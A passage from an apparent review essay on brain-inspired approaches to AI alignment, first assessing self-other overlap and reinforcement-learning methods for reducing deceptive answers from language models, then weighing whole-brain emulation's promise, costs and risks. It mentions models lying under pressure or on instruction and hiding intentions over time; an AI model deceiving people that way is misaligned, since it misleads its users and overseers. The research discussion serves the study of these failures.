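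The language experiments compared the method only with asking the model to be honest. A matched baseline would train the same weights on honest answers to the same scenarios. Another useful control would increase the overlap between two other people, such as Bob and Alice, to test whether the overlap has to involve the self. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reduce measured deception over whole conversations, without relying on brain research. The measure that agreed best with human judges, with a correlation of 0.79, was how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth, which is a more informative test than whether a model names one of two rooms.

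Later work has also set stricter standards for generalisation. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) requires a final test on the same kind of failure in a different domain or in new scenarios, and it treats lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different failures. It also adds open-ended conversations in situations that an automated auditor invents. The treasure hunt and escape room partly meet this standard, but each is a single story about hiding an object's location.

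*Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticises self-other overlap for relying mainly on intuition, and notes that the method depends on correctly locating a model's representations of itself and others. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simplified and propose testing models that hide their intentions over long periods. By late 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated the results or tried the method on a frontier model.

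### Whole-brain emulation

The most literal proposal is whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Supporters argue that an emulated person would have human values from the start, and that other people would know how to reason and work with them. Nobody would need to identify the right drives, because the copy would include them all.

A copy of a human brain would also include aggression and bias, and errors in the copy could change its character. Even a faithful copy might behave differently if it ran at many times human speed or existed in thousands of instances. The research could also be dangerous before it succeeded, because developers might learn enough about the cortex to build powerful brain-like AI while still lacking the details that give a particular person their values.

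Feasibility is the more immediate obstacle. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate from existing methods to estimate that mapping the connections of one human brain with electron microscopes would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. Finishing the imaging in a decade would take about 50,000 microscopes running in parallel. Most of the cost is for checking the maps by hand, which would take at least 300,000 person-years for a mouse brain alone. A newer method gives each neuron a molecular label that a light microscope can read. If these labels make manual checking unnecessary, they suggest that a map of a human brain could cost less than $1 billion and be possible within ten years.

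Emulating a brain would take more than a map of its connections, because the map doesn't directly show how strong most connections are, how they change with learning or how chemical signals alter them. Simulating the neurons in detail also takes a lot of computing time. In models of 30,000 to 50,000 neurons, one second of activity takes about 500 hours on a single processor core. If that time rose in proportion to the number of neurons, one second of a human brain would take roughly a billion hours. Much simpler model neurons make simulations with that many neurons possible, but nobody knows whether they preserve what matters.

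Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even including neighbouring fields. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats emulation as a separate route to AGI with clear milestones, such as scanning resolution. It cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimate of about a 50 per cent chance of emulation by 2064. Even if that estimate is right, emulation would probably come too late to make the first AGI safe.

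The most advanced brain emulation so far is of the fruit fly. Researchers simulated the whole brain with simple model neurons connected according to a map of the real one, and the simulation reproduced known circuits for feeding and grooming. Nobody has yet shown that an emulation preserves how an animal treats others, the property the safety argument depends on.
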